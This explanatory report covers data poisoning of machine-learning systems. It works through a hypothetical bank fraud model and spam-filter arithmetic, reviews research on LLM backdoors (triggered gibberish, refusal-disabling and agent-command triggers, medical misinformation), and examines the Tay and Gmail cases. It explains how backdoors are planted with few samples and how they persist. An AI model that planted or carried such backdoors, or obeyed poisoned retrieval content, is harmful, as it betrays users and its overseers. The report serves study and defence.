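# Data Poisoning of Deployed Machine-Learning Systems and Its Traces in Incident Records

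## What is data poisoning, and what records does a deployed system keep?

Data poisoning means deliberately manipulating the data that a machine-learning system learns from or draws on, in order to change how the system behaves. Such a system gets its rules from examples. Engineers give a program many past cases with the right answers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match. Anyone who can add to or change those examples has some influence over the rules, even without access to the program.

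The first known poisoning attack took place in 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers misled software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Both were research demonstrations that such attacks could work, not incidents in which somebody suffered a loss.

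### One system from end to end

This section uses a hypothetical bank, with invented numbers, to help explain the terms. The bank runs a payment-fraud classifier, a model that sorts card payments into fraudulent and legitimate.

The bank starts by collecting data. Each payment adds a row to a table, with columns for the amount, time, merchant, country, device and account age. Engineers call these columns features. The rows come from customers, merchants and thieves, since the bank cannot choose who writes to its data.

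Each row then needs a label, in this case "fraud" or "legitimate". The bank has too many payments to inspect by hand, about a million a week, so it labels a payment "fraud" when the customer disputes it or an analyst confirms a theft. It labels a payment "legitimate" if nobody disputes it within thirty days, so most labels are based only on the absence of a dispute.

Every Sunday night the bank trains a new version of its model on all labelled payments between thirty days and a year old. It retrains this often because of drift, which is a change over time, not caused by an attacker, in the inputs or in the correct answers. For example, customers start paying by phone or a holiday season arrives, and a model trained last spring begins to misjudge ordinary shopping.

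Before release, the engineers test the new version on payments they kept out of the training set. If it catches as much fraud as the old version, it goes into service on Monday. However, the test payments come from the same stream as the training payments, so anything an attacker has planted in one set may also be in the other.

Once deployed, the model scores each payment. The bank blocks the payments with the highest scores, sends the doubtful ones to analysts and lets the rest through. Disputes and analysts' verdicts then supply the labels for later training runs, so the model's scores help shape the data used to train later versions.

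The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, notes in *Development-time threats* that training data mostly exists only while developers are building a model. Continuous training on data from live use is an exception, because part of the training data then sits in the running system and needs protection there too. In the invented bank, a payment enters the training set when it is thirty days old and leaves when it is a year old. One poisoned sample, meaning a training example that an attacker has added or altered, would therefore be used to train about 48 weekly versions of the model in a row.

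### What the attacker wants

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. They distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, for instance by supplying a tampered model for others to build on. Their taxonomy classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim.

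Availability poisoning makes a model worse on most inputs, until its owner can no longer use it. Against the bank, a gang might open hundreds of accounts, buy groceries and train tickets, and dispute every payment. The rows look like everyday shopping but carry the label "fraud", so the next version of the model starts to block everyday shopping. The 2008 attack on spam filters worked in much the same way. The researchers wrote spam messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and after learning from them, the filter began to throw out good messages.

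Targeted poisoning causes errors only on inputs that the attacker has chosen. For example, a thief with a sham web shop wants the bank's fraud model to work normally everywhere except at his shop, because the bank would notice and replace a broken model. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a wider form, subpopulation poisoning, which affects every input that shares certain features. For the bank, these inputs could be all payments from new accounts in one country.

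A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. BadNets (2017), the best-known early example, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. For card payments, the trigger could be a rare combination of features, such as an amount ending in 37 cents at one type of merchant in the small hours. In a language model, it could be a phrase that switches off the model's refusals. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs. The attacker has to plant the association and later trigger it, so an investigator can look for traces of either step.

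Some of these aims are much more visible than others. Availability poisoning usually lowers the standard performance figures enough to be noticed. Suppose instead that the bank sees a thousand frauds a week, its model normally stops 900, and a backdoor lets ten more through. The catch rate falls from 90% to 89%, but chance alone moves the weekly figure by about that much, so someone watching only that figure would have no reason to look further.

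In the NIST taxonomy, the closest parallel to the bank's weekly retraining loop comes from industrial plants. Operators there often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant, because the normal sensor readings drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining, so that the detector later misses a real attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an availability attack, although causing the detector to miss specific attacks looks more like targeted poisoning. Their categories are useful, but they can overlap. The bank and the plant both retrain to correct for drift, and that retraining gives an attacker the chance to poison the model.

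### Wrong labels and right-looking ones

Attackers also differ in whether they can control the labels. In label flipping, the simplest method, the attacker creates training examples with wrong labels or changes the labels on existing ones. A dishonest analyst at the bank could mark stolen-card payments as legitimate. The gang that files false disputes can get payments mislabeled from outside the bank, because a rule labels disputed payments as "fraud". Vassilev and colleagues caution that label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to degrade a whole model. It is effective against a few chosen targets with several poisoned samples.

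In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned samples have labels that look correct. Vassilev and colleagues call this a realistic assumption when the attacker does not control the labelling, as in malware detection. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but its label comes from anti-virus signatures or another external method.

The bank's thirty-day rule creates the same situation. A thief can use his own cards to make several hundred small payments, all carrying the 37-cent pattern, and never dispute one. The bank correctly labels them legitimate, so an auditor has no false entry to find. The problem is the pattern across many rows and the purpose behind it. Months later, the thief uses the same pattern to make payments with stolen cards. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors that use altered labels.

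Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and watch the results. An intermediate case matters for finance, where the attacker does not have the bank's model but knows roughly which features such models use. A thief who has watched his own payments go through or fail for a year probably has this kind of partial knowledge.

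### How far the term reaches

Definitions of "data poisoning" differ on where the altered data is and whether anyone has to intend the harm.

Suppose the bank gives its analysts an assistant built on a large language model. Before it answers, the assistant searches a retrieval store, which here is a collection of old case notes. It also keeps facts from earlier conversations. Someone plants a case note claiming that the security team has cleared a certain merchant, and the assistant repeats this to every analyst who asks. Nobody has retrained the model, so its parameters are unchanged.

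Under the narrow definition, attacks on retrieval stores are not data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues limit poisoning to the training stage and classify these attacks as indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection means inserting text into a model's input so that it overrides the application designer's instructions. This is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. In the indirect form, the attacker places the text in a web page or document that the model reads, and never interacts with the model directly. Their taxonomy nonetheless uses the phrase "knowledge base poisoning" for attacks on retrieval stores.

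OWASP has changed what it counts as data poisoning over time. In an earlier edition of its list of risks for language-model applications, entry *LLM03* was titled "Training Data Poisoning". By 2025 the corresponding entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, covered data for pre-training (the first, general round of learning), fine-tuning (later training for a particular task) and embedding (converting text into numerical vectors, which retrieval systems use for search), though the same list has a separate entry for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings.

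OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August of that year. According to *Data poisoning*, an explainer by the security vendor Vectra AI, the new entry describes attacks and failures in which "an adversary (or unsafe process)" manipulates data or model artifacts. Under that wording, a careless import script could poison a model. Both earlier entries already included unverified training data and unwitting users among their examples, so the change is smaller than it looks. The trade publication SC Media reports that the 2026 edition still lists vector and embedding weaknesses separately, and Invicti, another vendor, reports that the persistence of attacks in an assistant's memory now falls under prompt injection. OWASP has therefore broadened the entry's treatment of intent, but it still covers much of the retrieval and memory problem in other entries.

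It is reasonable to limit the term "data poisoning" to training data, because altered training data and false stored records need different repairs. Altered training data changes the model, and deleting the data afterward does not undo the change. A false case note stops affecting new answers once somebody removes it from the store. An investigator, though, faces the same problem in both cases, since the system gave a wrong answer after somebody changed data it relied on.

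This report therefore uses "data poisoning" broadly, to mean deliberately corrupting training data, retrieval stores or an assistant's memory. Memory poisoning is the planting of false facts or instructions in what an assistant remembers between conversations. Findings that apply only to training data are labeled as such. Bad data that comes from an unsafe process, with no attacker, counts as accidental and not as poisoning.

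### What poisoning is not

People most often confuse poisoning with evasion, in which the attacker crafts an input that the model gets wrong without changing the model or its training data. A thief who splits one large purchase into six small ones to stay under the bank's threshold is evading the classifier. If he spends months teaching the classifier that such purchases are normal, he is poisoning it. Unlike evasion, poisoning leaves the model wrong for later payments too, including other people's.

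Poisoning is harder to distinguish from prompt injection, because a planted document can contain a false fact and a hidden instruction in the same paragraph. A workable test is whether the attacker gets the text into a store or memory that the system will use again. If so, the attack is also data poisoning in the broad sense, but if the text affects only one request, it is only prompt injection.

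Drift and accidental bad data have no attacker. For example, a supplier might change a currency code, causing the bank to record payments in yen as if they were dollars for two weeks. The next model version would then misjudge Japanese travellers. This could pass for targeted poisoning, because errors would rise suddenly in one group shortly after a retraining. Vassilev and colleagues reasonably leave such flaws out of their taxonomy of attacks, but an investigator has to consider them because intent is usually the last thing to be established and sometimes never is.

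### Why poisoning is an operational risk

Banks already have a category for this kind of trouble, called operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), guidance from the international body of banking supervisors, defines it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk, so it covers refunds and fines but not the loss of customers' goodwill.

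A poisoned fraud classifier can fit every part of that definition at once. The thief's attack is an external event, the thirty-day rule is an inadequate process, and the analyst who sells label changes is a failure of people. The retraining system fails too, because it puts a model trained on the bad rows into service without raising an alarm. The loss comes later than the bad data. In the example, the thief makes his small payments in March, the first affected model goes live in April, and the stolen cards appear in September. By then, roughly twenty versions have passed their release tests, gone live and been replaced.

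This delay makes the event hard to classify. The Basel Committee wants banks to use one common taxonomy for operational risk, and suggests that it can sort exposures by event type and cause and flag those that involve model risk or cyber risk. The September losses should get both flags but will probably get neither, because the refunds department sees them as stolen cards, which have their own code. The committee warns that an inconsistent taxonomy makes a bank more likely to miss or misfile its risks. This seems especially likely with poisoning, since the visible loss looks so much like the bank's ordinary losses.

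### Three layers of record

The evidence about such an event ends up in three kinds of record, with different authors and different purposes.

An operational log is a time-stamped record that a running system makes of events such as data writes, training runs and predictions. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the date, time and user each time a model is used, along with the inputs and outputs and the system's behaviour, partly so that staff can reconstruct incidents. An older OWASP page, *Threats through use*, also lists the model's version. Without the version, a bank that changes its model every week can see that a payment got a low score in September but not which version gave the score.

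Usage logs cover only the final stage of a poisoning. The March payments, the labels and the Sunday training runs belong to other systems, whose logs may have different owners and deletion dates. Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who changed it, links these stages. With good provenance, the bank can attempt a traceback, working from an observed wrong output to the poisoned samples that caused it. If the bank kept each week's model but not the rows used to train it, it can trace the output to a model but not to those samples.

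An incident record is a written account of a failure or attack, including the system affected, the effect and the cause. People write it, usually after the event and inside the organisation. The Basel Committee expects a bank's business units to report their loss events and control deficiencies, so a bank has a routine for producing such accounts. But an incident record exists only if somebody decided that there was an incident, and the cause it gives can be no more reliable than the investigation behind it. If nobody recognises a poisoning, staff may record in good faith only that the model underperformed and was retrained.

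An incident database collects incident records from many organisations, so outsiders can compare cases, which no single bank can do from its own files. It is also the record furthest removed from the original evidence. Thousands of log lines become a few pages in the bank's own record and perhaps a paragraph in the database, if the bank shares anything. The details that would distinguish poisoning from drift or a faulty import can easily be lost in this summarising.

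## How does poisoned data change a model, and how much does it take?

The simplest spam filters learn by counting words, so a poisoning attack on one can be followed with basic arithmetic. Suppose a company trains such a filter on 1,000 spam mails and 1,000 legitimate ones. The word "invoice" occurs in 10 spam mails (1%) and 200 legitimate ones (20%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.05. A ratio below 1 is evidence that a mail is legitimate, and a ratio above 1 is evidence that it is spam. To judge a mail, the filter multiplies the ratios of the mail's words, a method known as naive Bayes.

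Now an attacker gets 400 more mails into the training set, all containing "invoice" and all labelled spam. The word then occurs in 410 of 1,400 spam mails, about 29.3%, while its rate in legitimate mail stays at 20%. The new ratio is (410/1,400)/0.20, about 1.46, so the word now counts as evidence of spam. If the ratios for the other words in a supplier's mail multiply to 2 both before and after the attack, the mail's score rises from 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to 2 × 1.46, about 2.9. The filter used to deliver this mail and now blocks it.

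The attacker could have used fewer poisoned mails. At 238, the ratio reaches 1, and "invoice" no longer helps identify legitimate mail. The labels can all be correct. If the attacker adds "invoice" to real spam, people will correctly report it as spam. The 2008 attack on spam filters relied on much the same arithmetic.

The effect of the poisoned mails depends heavily on the size of the training set. With 100,000 mails of each kind and the same word rates, the same 400 poisoned mails would only move the ratio from 0.05 to 0.07, and the attacker would need 40,000 to reach 1.46. He could instead use a made-up word that no clean mail contains. Filters commonly add one imaginary occurrence to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so fifty spam mails with the made-up word would give it a ratio of about 49 in the small training set and about 51 in the large one. The extra clean mail barely changes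 the ratio because none of it contains the word. The number of poisoned mails needed therefore grows in proportion to the training set when the attacker wants to change the meaning of a common word, but stays fixed when he wants to give meaning to a new one.

### The attacker's problem in general form

Nobody can work out the effect on a neural network by hand, but the attacker's problem has the same shape. Call the clean training data C, the poisoned samples P and the model's parameters w. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest loss L, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The result depends on P:

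> ŵ(P) = the w that minimises L(w; C ∪ P)

The attacker controls only P. He has an objective of his own, A, which scores how well the finished model serves his purpose, and he looks for

> the P that maximises A(ŵ(P)), within his limits

The attacker's main limit is usually the budget, the share of the training set he can supply. In the spam example, the budget is 400 emails out of 2,400, and A is the ratio for "invoice".

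This is hard to solve directly because P affects A only through a complete training run, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* An attacker who changes one pixel of one poisoned image would have to train the model again to see exactly what the change did. Practical attacks use shortcuts, such as treating most of the network as fixed or comparing gradients, the lists of small parameter changes that would lower the loss on a given example. In gradient matching, the attacker adjusts the poisoned samples until training on them would move the parameters in roughly the direction that makes the model get the chosen input wrong.

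In targeted poisoning, A concerns a single input. The attacker picks the input and the wrong answer he wants for it, and A is high when the trained model readily gives that answer. He adds training samples that shift the boundary between two classes so that the unaltered input falls on the wrong side. He aims to keep the model's answers to other inputs the same.

A backdoor has a broader objective, because A covers every input to which the attacker will later add the trigger. A second part of A rewards normal behaviour on inputs without the trigger. The poisoned samples may share only the trigger and the label the attacker gives them, so training lowers the loss on them most easily by associating the trigger with that label. The attacker does not need to know in advance which inputs he will add the trigger to.

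Clean-label poisoning restricts P but not A. The attacker can change a sample's content, but its label must still look correct. The attack can be targeted or install a backdoor. For images, Xu and colleagues allow only changes too small for a person to see. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) mentions an earlier method that makes the network's internal representation of a poisoned image collide with that of the target. Suppose the target is a particular photograph of a plane. The attacker alters a picture of a bird so that its internal representation is close to the plane's. People still see a bird, so the label "bird" is correct. After training, the network assigns that region of its internal space to birds and therefore classifies the plane as a bird.

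Mohus and colleagues added an attack objective for image generators, which have no single correct output. Their attack changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. For example, a training set of 1,000 portraits might have 250 with a hat and a smile, 250 with only a hat, 250 with only a smile, and 250 with neither. The attacker adds a smile to 50 of the hat-only portraits and removes the smile from 50 of the smile-only portraits. There are still 500 hats and 500 smiles, but 300 portraits now show both, and the correlation has risen from 0 to 0.2. An auditor who counts hats and smiles separately would find no change. In tests on faces and food pictures, two image generators reproduced such planted associations with no visible loss of quality.

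### Wrong labels and backdoors on simple classifiers

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flipping and backdoors on small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. They used three standard classifiers. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine add up weighted pixel values, while the random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They trained each classifier on 8,000 images, with 5%, 10% or 20% of them poisoned.

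The label-flipping experiment gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, logistic regression's accuracy on the digits fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. That loss of 7.05 points was the largest in the experiment, but it is small for 1,600 false labels. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points. Random errors probably understate what an attacker could do, because they push the model in many directions at once, whereas the 400 spam mails all pushed it the same way on one word.

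For the backdoor, the researchers put a three-by-three-pixel white square in the corner of some training images and relabelled them all as one class. The trained models then assigned between 96.67% and 100% of test images with the square to that class. Accuracy on normal images fell by 3.3 percentage points in the worst case and by less than one point in 16 of the 18 conditions. The random forest, which wrong labels had barely affected, was the easiest to backdoor. On the digits, the attack worked every time at all three poisoning rates.

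The gap between the two attacks is far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences may well be. Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed and 2,000 test images, so a difference of half a point means little. The support vector machine did slightly better on clothing with 20% wrong labels than with 10%. Their lowest rate, 5%, was already 400 images, so the results don't show how few would have been enough.

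### Count against percentage in language models

Earlier work on poisoning large language models measured the poison as a percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage would mean an unrealistic number of poisoned documents, and the attack would seem to get harder as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed percentage. The researchers came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science.

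The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. The other half, which included only the two smaller sizes, received either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The 72 models include three for each combination of settings, trained with different random seeds.

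The researchers tested a model by giving it the opening of an unseen document, with or without the trigger, and letting it continue. They scored the continuation by its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable its tokens are. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant noticeably garbled text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The effect was about the same on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times as large for the smallest.

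The team also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the data. They then planted the same behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to get above 80% success, whether they used 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples in total.

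One reason may be that, like the made-up word in the spam filter, a trigger phrase that nobody else uses has no clean examples to dilute it, however much clean text there is. This is only an analogy, because the spam filter is a far simpler model. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the extra clean data. They also suspect that the number of separate training updates containing poison matters, because an attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same update.

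The figure of 250 documents applies to one behaviour, producing gibberish, which is about the simplest thing a trigger can make a model do. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Press accounts often repeat the figure as if it applied to any attack on any model.

### Whether the damage is permanent

ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* cites the 250-document result and adds that malicious inputs can stay in the system "indefinitely". This is fair as a claim about data, since a bad row stays in a table until somebody deletes it, and every model trained on the table learns from it. But the claim goes well beyond the study if it means that a trained model stays poisoned indefinitely.

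Souly and colleagues did not test later training on their gibberish models, but it weakened their other backdoors. When they continued training Pythia on clean text, the language switch faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. After 100,000 further clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero. In another test, they trained models directly to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the backdoor in Pythia nearly vanished. This last test favours the defender, who would not normally know which behaviour to train against. Still, the researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack that survives realistic later training.

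*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also suggests that backdoors are not necessarily permanent. Its experiments used open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor with a success rate above 90%. A round of clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor.

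The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested poisoning only the first, general stage of training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used three more clean stages, including preference training, to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. After all this training, the largest model still issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. It almost never issued the command without the trigger.

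Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command, so the success rate per attempt is lower than these percentages. The rate also depended on how the poisoned documents were worded, and a different design reduced it from 92.7% to 3.2%. The 0.1% of the text that was poisoned amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. When the team cut the number to 2,500, in a single run with the rare trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. This effect was much weaker than the gibberish that 250 documents reliably produced, despite using ten times as many documents, which suggests that harder behaviour takes more poisoned documents to teach.

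Preference training removed the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* but barely affected the one in Hu's models, which went from 92.0% to 91.3%. One plausible reason is that the clean training in the first case dealt with refusals, which the attacker had tampered with. Hu and colleagues suggest that their clean training taught the agent to follow instructions without contradicting what it had learned about the trigger. This cannot be the full explanation, because ordinary harmless examples were enough to wear away the Llama backdoor. The stage at which the attacker intervenes may also matter.

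Backdoors are not always permanent, but it is risky to assume that later training will remove them. Whether a backdoor lasts also depends on how the owner retrains the model. A bank that trains its fraud classifier from scratch every week will be rid of a backdoor soon after the last poisoned row leaves the training window. The developer of a large language model cannot afford to start from scratch so often and usually builds on its existing model.

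### False medical knowledge

A poisoned model can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They replaced a small part of it with AI-generated medical misinformation, trained models on the result and compared them with models trained on clean text.

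The figure that most reports repeat comes from an experiment on vaccines. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, which quotes the study, the researchers used 2,000 false articles to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. It is unclear from the quote whether this is a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, a relative rise would bring the rate to about 10.5%, and a percentage-point rise would bring it to 14.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at the same poisoning rate, but this also means little without the rate for a clean model.

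The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have had no warning of the poisoning. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted. An attacker who wants to spread doubt about one vaccine may therefore be unable to limit the damage to that vaccine, which would make the attack more harmful but also easier to notice.

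The researchers estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They multiplied 2,000 articles by twenty because LLaMA 2 had twenty times as much training text. This assumes that the poisoned percentage of the training text has to stay the same, which Souly and colleagues later found to be false for trigger phrases. The assumption may still be right here, because the web is full of accurate text about vaccines, which counteracts the false articles just as legitimate invoices counteract the attacker's spam. By the same logic, an attacker should need fewer articles to make a model repeat falsehoods about an obscure drug than about a common illness. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that names of specific medications are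 among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, while depression, stroke and blood pressure are among the most common.

### Which targets resist

An average success rate for targeted attacks can hide large differences between individual attacks. Xu and colleagues studied these differences using clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tried to make a classifier mistake each of 100 test photographs of planes for each of the nine other classes, which made 900 attacks, with eight trials each. The attacker could alter 1% of the training set, or 500 images.

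The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but few individual attacks had success rates near that average. The attack worked in all eight trials in 58.67% of cases and less than 40% of the time in another 17.44%.

The photographs that resisted attack were mostly those that clean models classify correctly early in training and keep getting right. The researchers trained 100 clean models, tested every photograph after each of 40 passes through the training data, and scored each photograph by the share of its 4,000 classifications that were correct. Among planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time against the 50 photographs with the highest scores and 93.83% of the time against the 50 with the lowest. Clean models classified one photograph of a car correctly 99.88% of the time, and only 22.22% of attacks on it succeeded.

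A model's confidence at the end of training cannot replace this record. Xu and colleagues tested attacks meant to make a model classify planes as birds, comparing two groups of photographs that the finished model classified with more than 99.8% confidence on average. The attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time against the group with the steadier record and 90.5% of the time against the group with the less steady one.

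The wrong answer that the attacker wants matters too. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% for the hardest wrong class to 93% for the easiest. The researchers tried to predict this from a clean model alone. They changed its parameters in one step, in the direction that favours the wrong answer, and recorded the smallest step that produced it:

> δ = the smallest η > 0 for which f(x; w − ηg) = y

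Here f(x; w) is the answer a model with parameters w gives to the target x, y is the wrong answer, and g is the gradient that points away from it. Attacks were usually harder when δ was larger, but the order was reversed for horses.

All these differences can be hard to see when attackers poison a large share of the training set. With 1% of the set poisoned, attacks on pictures of dogs succeeded 96.3% of the time against the resistant ones and 98.8% against the vulnerable ones. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were 26.3% and 66.2%.

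The measure is better at picking out extremes than at ranking ordinary cases. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of the main attack was only −0.14, although it reached −0.51 for another attack. It failed on TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, where in one test the photographs with the worst record were the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class, which left the models poorly trained. The poison may also have had little to do with some of the easy successes. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of photograph and wrong class, the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted. The researchers removed these combinations before comparing the classes.

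Xu and colleagues conclude that averages overstate what current attacks can do, and that researchers should report results on the hardest targets. That makes sense for an attacker who needs one particular input to fail. But the thief with the sham web shop from the bank example can choose the amount, the hour and the type of card. He can look for a payment that fraud models already tend to misclassify, so the average understates his chance of success. Xu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training method, and they note that success drops severely without such knowledge. Their findings do not carry over to backdoors, which they left out because the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends largely on the trigger and much less on the target.

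### How close the experiments come to systems in use

None of these researchers poisoned the pretraining of a commercial language model. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text. LLaMA 2, now an old model, was trained on almost eight times as much. Hu and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion parameters. Their attack succeeded more often as model size increased, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the ordinary-looking trigger. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but say they could not afford to check.

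The evidence closest to real products comes from fine-tuning experiments. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning service that paying customers use. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which GPT-4o's benchmark scores changed little after training on poisoned medical data. In both cases the researchers altered only their own copy of the model, so the results are most relevant to companies that fine-tune commercial models on data they have not checked.

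Experiments on ordinary classifiers differ from deployed systems more in the kind of data than in size. Many firms run a random forest or a logistic regression on a modest table of data, so the models that Khan and Abusaqer tested are realistic enough. But their images of digits and clothes are not realistic test data, and neither are the small photographs that Xu and colleagues used. Payment records, for example, have fewer features than images have pixels, and a thief cannot set all of them freely.

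All of these experiments also began with the poisoned samples already in the training set, because the researchers had put them there themselves.

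## How has poisoned data reached systems in use?

Outside the laboratory, an attacker first has to get poisoned data into the system. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that most researchers skip this step. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

People have tried other routes, and some got bad data into systems in use, but it is much harder to show that a model changed as a result. The American non-profit MITRE describes several of these cases in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which labels each attack as an incident or an exercise.

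### User feedback: Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular users. An abusive message could therefore become training data and affect Tay's later answers to everybody, or stay in one user's record and affect only later answers to that user.

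Within a day Tay was posting racist and offensive tweets. The tweets were public, so anyone could notice the problem without an internal log. Microsoft took Tay offline, and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. He did not explain what the vulnerability was.

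MITRE attributes the attack to users of the message board 4chan, who kept sending Tay racist and offensive language. They also used its "repeat after me" function, which made Tay repeat whatever a user had typed. In MITRE's account, this skewed Tay's dataset until the bot produced similar language unprompted in conversations with innocent users.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay did not need to learn anything to repeat a sentence on command. It could have done so in reply to the first message after launch, with the model as Microsoft had built it. A screenshot of an offensive tweet is therefore weak evidence of data poisoning unless it also shows the message Tay was answering.

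eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as parroting at first and ultimately generating such conversations of its own. That is what learning from users would look like. But Microsoft had also trained Tay on public data before launch, and a model that has already seen ugly language can produce it when a user steers the conversation that way. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which fits the repeat command at least as well as it fits training. So does Lee's promise to fix a "specific vulnerability", since a company can switch off a command more easily than it can stop a chatbot from learning bad things.

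Tay's logs could show whether the attack on it was data poisoning, if they include the message that preceded each offensive tweet and the time of every training run. If Microsoft did not retrain Tay during its day online, users cannot have changed the model, although they may still have changed what it stored about them. MITRE lists Microsoft's post as one of four references for the case, but the post does not support the claim about learning. The attack is a confirmed incident, and MITRE labels it as one. Tay is probably the most famous example given of data poisoning, but it remains doubtful that the attack was data poisoning.

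### User feedback: the Gmail spam filter

Gmail users can correct the spam filter's mistakes, and spammers can use the same feature to mislead it. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

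In the word-counting filter from the invoice example, these false reports would add the words spammers often use to the counts for legitimate mail. Eventually, words that had once marked a message as spam would help it get through. Gmail handles far more mail than that filter, which would explain why the spammers needed so many reports.

Bursztein calls this model skewing. He distinguishes it from the opposite attack, feedback weaponization, in which attackers use reports or ratings to get legitimate content punished. The gang that files false disputes against the bank is weaponizing feedback, as was the attacker who taught the filter to block invoices. Bursztein's example is a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. He doesn't mention any model that learned from those ratings, so the CNN case may have been ballot-stuffing rather than data poisoning.

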